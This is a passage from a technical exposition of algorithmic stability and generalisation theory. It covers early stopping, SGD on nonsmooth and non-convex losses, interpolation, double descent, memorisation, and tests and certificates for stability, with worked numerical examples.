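| 15 | 0.053 | 0.397 | 0.042 | 0.158 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.497 | 0.000 | 0.247 | 0.247 |

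The comparison works well here, because the optimisation error is always 1.25 times the squared bias and the gap is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions. Stopping after fifteen steps gives an excess risk of 0.20, the same as the best penalty. In every row, the sum of optimisation error and gap is 0.25 more than the excess risk, because the least squares fit has an expected training error of 0.75 while the noise is 1. Since this difference is constant, it doesn't affect the best time to stop.

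The comparison works so well because the model contains the true predictor, so the only bias comes from stopping early. A straight line fitted to Bishop's sine curve until training converges has no optimisation error but still has a large bias. Uniform stability also differs from variance, for the reasons given earlier, so the comparison is a useful guide to what happens during training but not an exact equivalence.

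Chen and colleagues also simulated logistic regression with 2,000 examples. With 20 features, the optimisation error accounted for most of the test error and there was little reason to stop early. With 200 features, Nesterov's method began to overfit, and the sum of the estimated stability and the optimisation error followed the test error closely. A uniform convergence bound of order √(d/n) can't be used to decide when to stop, because it is the same at every step.

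### Losses with corners

The argument that shared examples never push the runs apart requires a smooth loss. The absolute error and the hinge loss both have corners, where the gradient jumps. With the loss |w| and a step size of 0.01, two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.009 and 0.009. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018, although both used the same example.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much damage this can do. Convexity still guarantees that g·u is not negative, so a shared step increases the squared distance by at most η²‖g‖², which is at most 4η²L². Squared distances add up, so T shared steps can separate the runs by at most 2ηL√T. With the steps on the differing example included, the bound becomes

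$$\gamma\le4L^2\Big(\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big) .$$

The second term is the smooth bound with a larger constant. The first is new, and it does not shrink as n grows unless the step size does. For one pass with η = 1/√n it equals 4L², so the bound is useless. A better analysis could improve this bound by at most a constant factor, because Bassily and colleagues construct problems in which the weights move this far, up to a constant factor, for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. These problems need at least min(T, 1/η²) weights.

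Taking far more steps, each far smaller, can restore stability. Fitting the data well requires the total ηT to be of order √n, and keeping the new term small requires η√T to be of order 1/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives √T of order n, so T must be of order n². For 10,000 examples and L = B = 1, this means 100 million steps of size 0.00000025, or 10,000 passes over the data, and gives a bound of 0.04 on excess risk.

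Yet one ordinary pass is enough to learn, whether or not the loss has corners. During the first pass, every example is new when SGD uses it, so the gradient on that example is an unbiased estimate of the risk's gradient. SGD therefore minimises the risk directly, and with a suitable step size its expected excess risk is at most BL/√n, or 0.01 in this case. The proof does not use stability or training error.

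### What can go wrong on the second pass

Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, asked what happens to this guarantee when training continues. For convex losses with corners, they proved that from the end of the second pass onward the worst-case excess risk is of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt T$$

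for up to n passes, capped at a constant. With η = 1/√n, the excess risk after one pass shrinks as 1/√n, but after two passes it may not shrink at all.

The construction starts from Feldman's problem, in which a special vector that has never been active has a lower training loss than expected loss. SGD on that problem alone would stay at the origin, where every example has its lowest loss. Vansover-Hager and colleagues add a second term to the loss to steer the weights. During the first pass the weights stay close to the origin, but tiny changes in them record which examples SGD has already used. By the second pass the weights encode the whole sample, and the gradients, which depend on the weights, move them to a special vector that no training example activated. This can't happen during the first pass because no one can tell which vectors will remain inactive until SGD has used the last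 example.

Full-batch gradient descent has no such safe period, because its first step depends on every example. Vansover-Hager and colleagues credit Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) with the first proof that full-batch gradient descent can have an excess risk of order η√T. That proof required a number of weights exponential in n, which later work reduced to order n. If SGD picks examples at random instead of in passes, overfitting can begin after about n ln n steps (about 92,000 for 10,000 examples), when it has probably used every example.

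These are worst cases, and their constants are tiny. For 34 passes or more, the main lemma's lower bound on the excess risk is only about 0.00004, even when η√T is 1. The theorem shows that the excess risk can fail to shrink as n grows, but not that a second pass usually does noticeable harm.

Smaller steps again help. If the user plans for two passes and sets η to order n^(−3/4), both terms are of order n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for a single pass. It takes about n passes to bring the rate back to 1/√n. For smooth losses, the bound of Hardt and colleagues rules out such a sudden change, because each extra pass at η = 1/√n adds at most 2L²/√n to γ. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how large the excess risk can become for smooth losses.

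They also prove that, after a single pass, a predictor can do much worse on its training data than on fresh data. With η = 1/√n, there are problems in which the empirical risk stays a constant amount above its minimum with probability one half, although the expected excess risk is of order 1/√n. This happens because the weights drift towards a vector that happened to be active in the early training examples but is almost never active in new ones. Stability bounds on the generalisation gap must be large enough to cover this case, so they can't explain why one pass works. From the second pass onward, they give the right order for the excess risk itself.

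### Networks and other non-convex losses

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. Near the top of a hill in the loss, two runs on either side roll down in opposite directions, and a shared step can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + ηs. Over many steps these factors multiply to as much as

$$\prod_t(1+\eta_ts)\le\exp\Big(s\sum_t\eta_t\Big) .$$

With s = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, the product exceeds 10⁴³ after 10,000 steps. If ηₜ is at most c/t, the step sizes add up to at most about c ln T, so the product grows no faster than a power of T. This is why the theorem of Hardt and colleagues for smooth non-convex losses requires steps that shrink at least as fast as 1/t.

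The proof also uses the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it meets the example that differs. The probability that it does so in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. Otherwise the runs are still identical at t₀, by which time the steps are small. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\gamma\le\frac{t_0}{n}+\frac{2L^2}{s(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{sc},$$

and the best choice of t₀ gives

$$\gamma\le\frac{1+1/(sc)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{sc+1}}\,T^{\frac{sc}{sc+1}} .$$

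With n = 10,000 and L = s = c = 1, the bound is 0.028 after one pass and 0.28 after 100 passes. It reaches 1 after about 1,250 passes. With c = 9, the bound is 0.59 after one pass.

With c = 1, the step sizes add up to 9.8 after one pass and only 16.7 after a thousand, so the later passes hardly train the network. Full-batch gradient descent doesn't benefit from the early period, because every step uses every example. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses.

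The analysis gives a reason for several common practices in training networks. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, reduces the factor 1 + ηs. Clipping large gradients limits L. Dropout, in the simplified form the analysis covers, sets part of each gradient to zero, which shortens each step.

Hardt and colleagues also trained networks that were standard in 2015, including image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a small language model. They trained each network twice with the same random seed, on datasets that differed in one example, and measured the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. The distance between the weights grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and it tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. On ImageNet, the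 weights diverged faster when the differing example came at the start of a pass through the data than at the end.

The CIFAR-10 runs used constant step sizes, for which the non-convex theorem gives no useful bound. The experiments showed that the networks were far more stable than the theorem guarantees when a random training example was replaced. They did not test the worst-case replacement, which uniform stability also has to cover.

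### Slower decay for homogeneous networks

Later work tried to remove the 1/t requirement. Some papers allow constant steps but assume that the slope of the loss can vanish only at its minimum, which makes the problem close to a convex one. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of the network instead. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H. A network of H layers is H-homogeneous if it has no constant terms and each unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). Deeper networks are also H-homogeneous if the weights in all but H layers are normalised to a fixed length.

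For a classifier that predicts the sign of such an output, only the direction of the weight vector matters. Ma and colleagues therefore follow the direction and ignore the length. A step of size η changes the direction as much as a step of size

$$\eta\,\|w\|^{H-2}$$

would if the weights had length 1. With H = 3, this effective step can shrink as 1/t while η shrinks only as 1/√t, provided that the weights themselves shrink as 1/√t. The argument of Hardt and colleagues then applies to the directions and bounds the expected gap by a constant times

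$$\frac1n\,T^{\frac{m}{m+1}} ,$$

where the constant m takes the place of sc. In general the theorem covers steps of order t^((H−4)/2), so constant steps correspond to H = 4.

Steps of order 1/√t are much closer to those used in practice. Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that it learned faster and reached higher accuracy with 1/√t steps than with 1/t steps. But under the theorem, the direction of the weights still can't change any faster than before. The theorem relies on a loss that makes the weights shrink. The main result uses max(0, −yf(x)), which is zero for every correct prediction. When it isn't zero, shrinking the weights always reduces it. The cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use can instead fall as the weights grow, because longer weights make correct predictions more confident. Ma and colleagues extend the result to some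 other losses, but only to those with at least a relaxed form of homogeneity.

The theorem also requires that the labels are noisy, so that the lowest risk with weights of length 1 is some σ² > 0, and that the training loss, measured at the same length, never falls below σ²/2. Some lower limit on the training loss is unavoidable, because the risk is at least σ² and a training loss below σ²/2 would leave a gap of at least σ²/2 however large n is. The theorem therefore does not apply to a network trained until it fits its noisy labels exactly.

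## Models that fit their training data exactly

A predictor interpolates its training data if its empirical risk is zero. Bishop's ninth-order polynomial and the nearest-neighbour classifier both do this, but only the polynomial is useless between the training points. Many large neural networks also interpolate noisy data and still predict well. Their training error cannot show how well they predict on new data, because it would be zero whether they predicted well or badly.

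### Interpolation and uniform stability

A rule that fits every possible sample exactly has γ = M, because changing one training example's label and retraining raises the loss on the original example from 0 to its maximum. A rule that interpolates only some samples can still be stable, like the support vector machine described earlier. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested which kind of rule the neural networks of the time were in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. The table shows runs without weight decay or random cropping of the images.

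| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. These accuracies give a lower bound on the instability. If a network fits a random label with probability 0.993, changing one label raises the expected 0-1 loss at the old label from at most 0.007 to at least 0.993. Hence γ is at least 0.98 for the CIFAR-10 networks and, by the same calculation, at least 0.90 for the ImageNet one.

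Zhang and colleagues object to uniform stability on more general grounds. It depends only on the algorithm, so it is the same for true labels as for random ones. Inception's generalisation gap is 0.90 with random labels, so any bound based on γ must allow for a gap that large, even with true labels, where the gap is only 0.14.

A network does not need to be especially large to fit its training data exactly. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses d parameters to project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. Each input has a hidden unit that outputs zero up to a position just before that input and then rises. A unit therefore affects only its own input and those further right, so the output weights can be set from left to right, each fitting one input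 without changing the fit to earlier ones. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this takes about 103,000 parameters.

The fact that models can fit random labels counts against the idea that training in effect searches only a small class of simple predictors. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a small class could not fit such labels, so training error would stay high. Explicit penalties don't restrict training to a small class either. Weight decay and random cropping together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, but Inception still fitted random labels with weight decay switched on. Training may still find a simple predictor when the labels allow one and a complicated one when they don't. Any stability measure that captured this would have to depend on the data.

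### The gap becomes the risk

On-average stability does depend on the data, and it always equals the expected generalisation gap. With zero training error, the gap is the risk, so

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_S\,R(A(S)) .$$

On-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, which for Inception is about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. It distinguishes the two cases only because it is the quantity we wanted to bound. The "no free lunch" theorem also rules out a useful bound that holds for all distributions. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe the dilemma in terms of classes of predictors: a small class guards against overfitting and a universal one against underfitting, but nothing guards against both on every problem.

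In the closing discussion of their 2019 paper, Bousquet and colleagues suggest replacing the training error with the leave-one-out error, which doesn't vanish when a rule interpolates. The definition of uniform stability must then exclude test points that belong to the training set, because an interpolating rule has to change its predictions at those points to fit their labels.

That exclusion is too narrow. If the rule returns continuous functions, then changing (x, 0) to (x, 1) also moves predictions at inputs very close to x from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the largest change is still M. The one-nearest-neighbour rule doesn't return continuous functions, but removing a training point can reverse the prediction at any new point whose nearest neighbour was the removed point and whose next neighbour has the other label. Averaging the change over test points helps, and this leads back to hypothesis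 stability. Bousquet and colleagues say that extending their results to hypothesis stability, or proving useful stability for realistic interpolating algorithms, would take more work. Extra conditions would probably be necessary too, since Kearns and Ron showed that bounds for the leave-one-out error must in general grow as 1/δ.

### An interpolating version of ridge regression

The ridge regression example with 200 examples, 50 features and noise of variance 1 can show how a model fits noise exactly without harm. Its best penalty was λ = 0.25. We can then remove the penalty and give every input a million extra features unrelated to the target, each random with mean zero and variance 0.00005. The extra features of one input have a squared length of about 50, while those of two different inputs have an inner product of only about 0.05 in size.

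Many weight vectors now fit the data exactly. The shortest of them predicts

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,(x_i\cdot x),\qquad c=K^{-1}y ,$$

where K holds the inner products between training inputs. The extra features add about 50 to each diagonal entry of K and almost nothing elsewhere. Ridge regression on the original 50 features adds nλ = 50 to the same diagonal, so both methods have nearly the same coefficients c.

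The extra features add a random term with variance of about 0.0002 to the prediction at a new input, while at a training input they add the error that ridge regression would have left there. The interpolating fit is therefore the ridge fit with a very narrow spike at each training point. In the table, the new data have the same values of the 50 original features as the training inputs, but newly drawn extra features and targets.

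| | Ridge, λ = 0.25 | Shortest exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.80 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out error | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Risk | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected gap | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Variance at a new input | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Interpolation triples the gap, and with it the on-average stability, but leaves bias, variance and risk as they were. The leave-one-out error remains a good estimate. For the shortest exact fit it also costs no further training, because the error at the i-th example when that example is left out is

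$$y_i-f_{S^{\setminus i}}(x_i)=\frac{(K^{-1}y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}} ,$$

and one matrix inversion gives all n of these.

### Which exact fit to choose

Gradient descent on least squares, started from zero, converges to the exact fit with the smallest norm. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, ask whether this fit is also the most stable. They measure stability by the average increase in the loss at a training point when that point is left out, which for an interpolating rule is the expected leave-one-out error.

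With squared loss, this increase is at most a constant times the distance between the two fitted functions, multiplied by a term that grows with their norms. Rangamani and colleagues bound this distance for every pair of exact fits, one to the full sample and one to the sample with an example removed. Their bound is smallest when both fits have the smallest possible norm, which also minimises the term that grows with the norms. For kernel methods, the bound depends on the condition number of the kernel matrix K, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. When this ratio is large, small changes in the targets can cause large changes in the coefficients.

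They also ran a simulation with 200 examples, 1,000 normally distributed features and no noise. They took the shortest exact fit and added vectors at right angles to all the training inputs, which leaves the training error at zero. The test error rose with the length of the added vector.

Rangamani and colleagues conclude that the shortest exact fit has the best test error of all exact fits. Minimising an upper bound doesn't establish this, and the simulation contains a counterexample. The data have no noise, so the true weight vector w also fits them exactly, and its test error is zero. The shortest exact fit recovers only the part of w that lies within the span of the 200 inputs, on average a fifth of its squared length. Its test error is therefore about 80% of the error from predicting zero everywhere. When w is unknown, there is good reason to prefer the shortest fit to one with a random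 addition, but that is a weaker claim than theirs.

The bound also fails to show that more data helps. For linear regression, its main term is the length of the target vector divided by the smallest singular value of the data matrix. In the simulation, with 1,000 features and w of length 1, this term is about 0.8. It would still be about 0.8 if the numbers of examples and features both doubled.

### Variance near the interpolation threshold

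With 250 features instead of 1,000, the same term would be about 8. The smallest singular value approaches zero as the number of features d approaches n, the interpolation threshold at which an exact fit first becomes possible. Variance also rises near this threshold. A simple case has 200 examples with normally distributed features, noise of variance 1, and a true weight vector of length 1 whose direction is uniformly random. The model is fitted by least squares, using the exact fit with the shortest weight vector when there are more features than examples.

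| Features d | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 190 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 210 | 0.002 | 22 | 22 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.01 |

Near the threshold, the data barely determine some directions of the weight vector, and fitting the noise in those directions requires very large weights. Beyond the threshold, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the shortest of them has moderate weights. The variance is lower with 2,000 features than with 50, so the number of parameters is a poor predictor of variance.

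The excess risk also falls after the peak, but here it never gets below 1, the excess risk of predicting zero everywhere. The extra features dilute the signal, and bias grows. A very large model can beat the best small one only if the added features are useful, or at least harmless, as the tiny features were in the ridge example.

Real data can meet this condition. In 2019 Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits by least squares on random features. Test error peaked at 10,000 features and then fell below its earlier minimum as more were added, a pattern they named double descent. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at 10,000 features.

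Other researchers measured bias and variance in neural networks directly, by training the same network on different samples. Neal and colleagues reported in 2018 that both could fall as networks became wider. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that bias fell steadily with width while variance first rose and then fell. The shape of the total error depends on which of the two is larger. With clean labels, the fall in bias may hide the peak in variance. Adding label noise raises that peak until the total error shows a double descent.

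Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar replied in 2023 that the curves descend a second time because error is plotted against the wrong measure of complexity. They replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters, based on how strongly predictions at new inputs weight the individual training targets. With this measure, the curves for the trees, boosted models and linear regressions that Belkin and colleagues had studied returned to the classical U shape.

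For the models in the table above, a measure of this kind gives about 67 effective parameters with 50 features, over 4,000 with 190 features and 50 with 1,000 features. By that count, the model with 1,000 features is simpler than the one with 50. But in linear regression, this effective number is the variance due to noise, multiplied by n and divided by the noise variance, so variance necessarily rises with it. Nobody can work out the number in advance from a network's architecture.

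### When accuracy requires memorising

Interpolation neither helped nor hurt in the ridge example. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, first released in 2019, Feldman argued that a learner must fit isolated examples to be accurate when much of the data comes from a long tail of rare subgroups, such as unusual views of an object.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and 20% of all data comes from 2,000 rare subgroups. Each subgroup has a frequency of one in 10,000 and a label of 0 or 1 that nothing else in the data predicts. About 37% of these subgroups, or 736, will appear exactly once in the training sample, and those 736 make up 7.4% of future data. A learner that memorises their labels gets all those cases right. One that treats single examples as possible noise has to guess and gets half of them wrong, which adds 3.7 percentage points to its error.

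Uniform stability forces the learner to guess. Let p₁ be the probability of predicting 1 for a subgroup when its only training example has the label 1, and p₀ the same probability when that label is 0. Changing the label replaces one example, so p₁ − p₀ is at most γ. If both labels are equally likely, the probability of an error on this subgroup is

$$\tfrac12\big(p_0+1-p_1\big)\ge\frac{1-\gamma}{2} .$$

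With γ = 0.01, the learner loses almost the full 3.7 points. The unstable learner does better because a single example is the only information about its subgroup.

The argument depends on how isolated the rare cases are. If a rare subgroup shares enough features with common ones, a learner can classify it without memorising anything. The rare cases must also usually be labelled correctly, since memorising a wrong label spreads the mistake to the rest of the subgroup.

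Feldman and Zhang tested this on image classifiers in 2020. They scored each training image by how much more often networks labelled it correctly when it was in their training set than when it was not, which is pointwise hypothesis stability for a single example. They estimated the scores by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. Removing images with high scores, which are highly memorised, lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. They also found many pairs in which one memorised training image was largely responsible for the right answer on one similar-looking test image. These results support the argument for the datasets they used, although some highly memorised images may be mislabelled, and removing those should improve accuracy.

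### Uniform convergence over typical predictors

Defenders of the capacity approach can drop all predictors that training would never return in practice, and ask for uniform convergence over the rest. Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that even this can fail for an algorithm that predicts well. A version of their example needs only 100 training examples. One coordinate of each input equals its label, which is 1 or −1. A million others are random noise with a total squared length of about 200. The algorithm takes one gradient step from zero, which amounts to predicting the sign of

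$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{100}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x) .$$

For a new input with label y, the first coordinate contributes 100y and the noise contributes a random amount of magnitude about 2, so the classifier makes essentially no mistakes on new data. For a training input, the input's own noise adds another 200y, so the classifier also labels it correctly.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives another typical sample, because the noise is symmetric. On this sample the classifier's output is about 100y − 200y = −100y, so it gets every example wrong. Its empirical risk there is 1, while its risk is 0. Both the sample and the predictor are typical, so a bound on the difference between risk and empirical risk that holds for all typical predictors can't be below about 1.

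Stability analysis works easily in this case. Removing a training example changes the output at a new input by about 1, and changes the output at the example itself from about 300y to 99y. Neither change alters a predicted label, so hypothesis stability and pointwise hypothesis stability are both practically zero.

The example is limited because the empirical risk is far above the risk, while users mainly worry about the opposite. It would not violate a one-sided requirement that risk never exceed empirical risk by much. Ebtekar and colleagues cite results on both sides and consider it unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks don't overfit.

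### Testing an algorithm for stability

The leave-one-out error is a reliable estimate for an interpolating network only if the training algorithm is stable at new points. Researchers can rarely prove this for a large network, but they can try to test for it empirically. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2021) proved the limit on such tests that Soloff and colleagues cite in their work on bagging.

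They count an algorithm as stable if removing one example makes a large change to the prediction at a new point with probability at most q. For a black-box test, which can run the algorithm on real or invented data but can't inspect its code, the probability of certifying an unstable algorithm must never exceed α. If N labelled examples are available, and the data take continuous values, the probability of certifying even a perfectly stable algorithm is at most

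$$\alpha\,(1-q)^{-N/n} .$$

The proof takes a data value that the test will never try and alters the algorithm so that it misbehaves whenever its training data contain that value. It also alters the distribution so that the value appears in slightly more than a fraction q of samples of size n, which makes the altered algorithm unstable. But with probability about (1 − q)^(N/n), the value is absent from all N available examples, and the test then runs exactly as it would have with the original algorithm. The probability of certifying the original, multiplied by (1 − q)^(N/n), is therefore at most α.

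The table uses α = q = 0.05.

| Available data, as a multiple of n | Highest chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 8.4% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 59 | 100% |

A test needs about 584,000 labelled examples to certify with near certainty that an algorithm is stable when trained on n = 10,000 examples. If the number of labelled examples, N, is a whole multiple of n, no test can do better than a simple procedure that splits the data into separate sets of size n, trains the algorithm on each set with and without one example, and counts the large changes in prediction. Resampling and simulated data do not improve on this. Knowing that the algorithm returns only very simple predictors, such as constants, helps little, because the way it chooses among them can still be arbitrarily complicated.

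Real data take finitely many values, so a test could in principle try them all. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, show that this exhaustive search is essentially the only way to reliably certify stability when data are limited. It is feasible for a handful of yes-or-no features, but not for images. They also show that a fixed amount of computing limits what a test can achieve. A randomised algorithm may be unstable only for certain random seeds, and a test that uses ten training runs on n examples can try only ten seeds. With α = q = 0.05, such a test certifies a perfectly stable algorithm at most 8.4% of the time, however much data it has.

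Assuming stability instead of testing it also has limits. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, study tests of an algorithm's average risk over all samples of size n. With n + 1 examples from a balanced two-class problem, a test with α = 0.05 can detect better-than-chance performance at most about 10% of the time, even for an algorithm that is always right. For losses between 0 and 1, the same kind of limit holds even if hypothesis stability is assumed to be at most 2/n. Only a stronger assumption, that stability is of smaller order than 1/n, removes the difficulty.

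This is consistent with the leave-one-out bound, which concerns the risk of the one predictor trained on the data at hand. With β_hyp = 2/n and n = 10,000, that risk is within 0.11 of the leave-one-out error with 95% confidence, but it can differ greatly from the average risk over other training samples. As Luo and Barber emphasise, the hard problem is to judge the algorithm, since a held-out set is enough to judge a model it has trained.

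### Certified bounds

The black-box limits do not apply to a method that analyses the training procedure instead of only running it. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use one such method, Abstract Gradient Training. At each training step, it computes an interval for every weight that contains the weight's value for any dataset that differs from the real one in at most k examples. Passing a new input through the network with these intervals as weights gives a range for the loss on that input, and the width of the range is an upper bound on how much replacing up to k examples can change that loss.

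Such a certificate covers only datasets near the observed one, while the expected gap averages over all samples. To connect them, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute a limit Uₖ on the stability of every dataset within k replacements, and take

$$B=\max_{0\le k\le n}U_k\,e^{-k/\sqrt n} .$$

B bounds an exact quantity whose logarithm, because of the discount, changes by at most 1/√n when one example is replaced. By McDiarmid's inequality, the expected gap is therefore at most about 3.9B with 95% confidence. If every Uₖ were 1/n, this bound would be 0.008 for 500 examples.

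Most of the experiments used 500 training examples and a single hidden layer of 16 units, applied to fixed features from an image network or a language model. The certificates were orders of magnitude tighter than other bounds with a valid proof, and took a few seconds to compute. An earlier data-dependent bound, estimated numerically, repeatedly fell below the true gap on a simple two-class problem. The certificates become looser as networks get deeper or train for longer, because the intervals widen at each step. They bound the expected gap, and the version that bounds the gap on the observed sample is considerably weaker.

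Tightening the intervals cannot help when a network interpolates every sample. One replacement can add the test input to the training data with either label, so the certified range for the loss on that input must include both 0 and M, which makes every Uₖ equal to M. The networks in these experiments were trained for a limited number of steps with clipped gradients, which restricts how far a single example can move the weights but also makes it harder to learn a rare case from one example.
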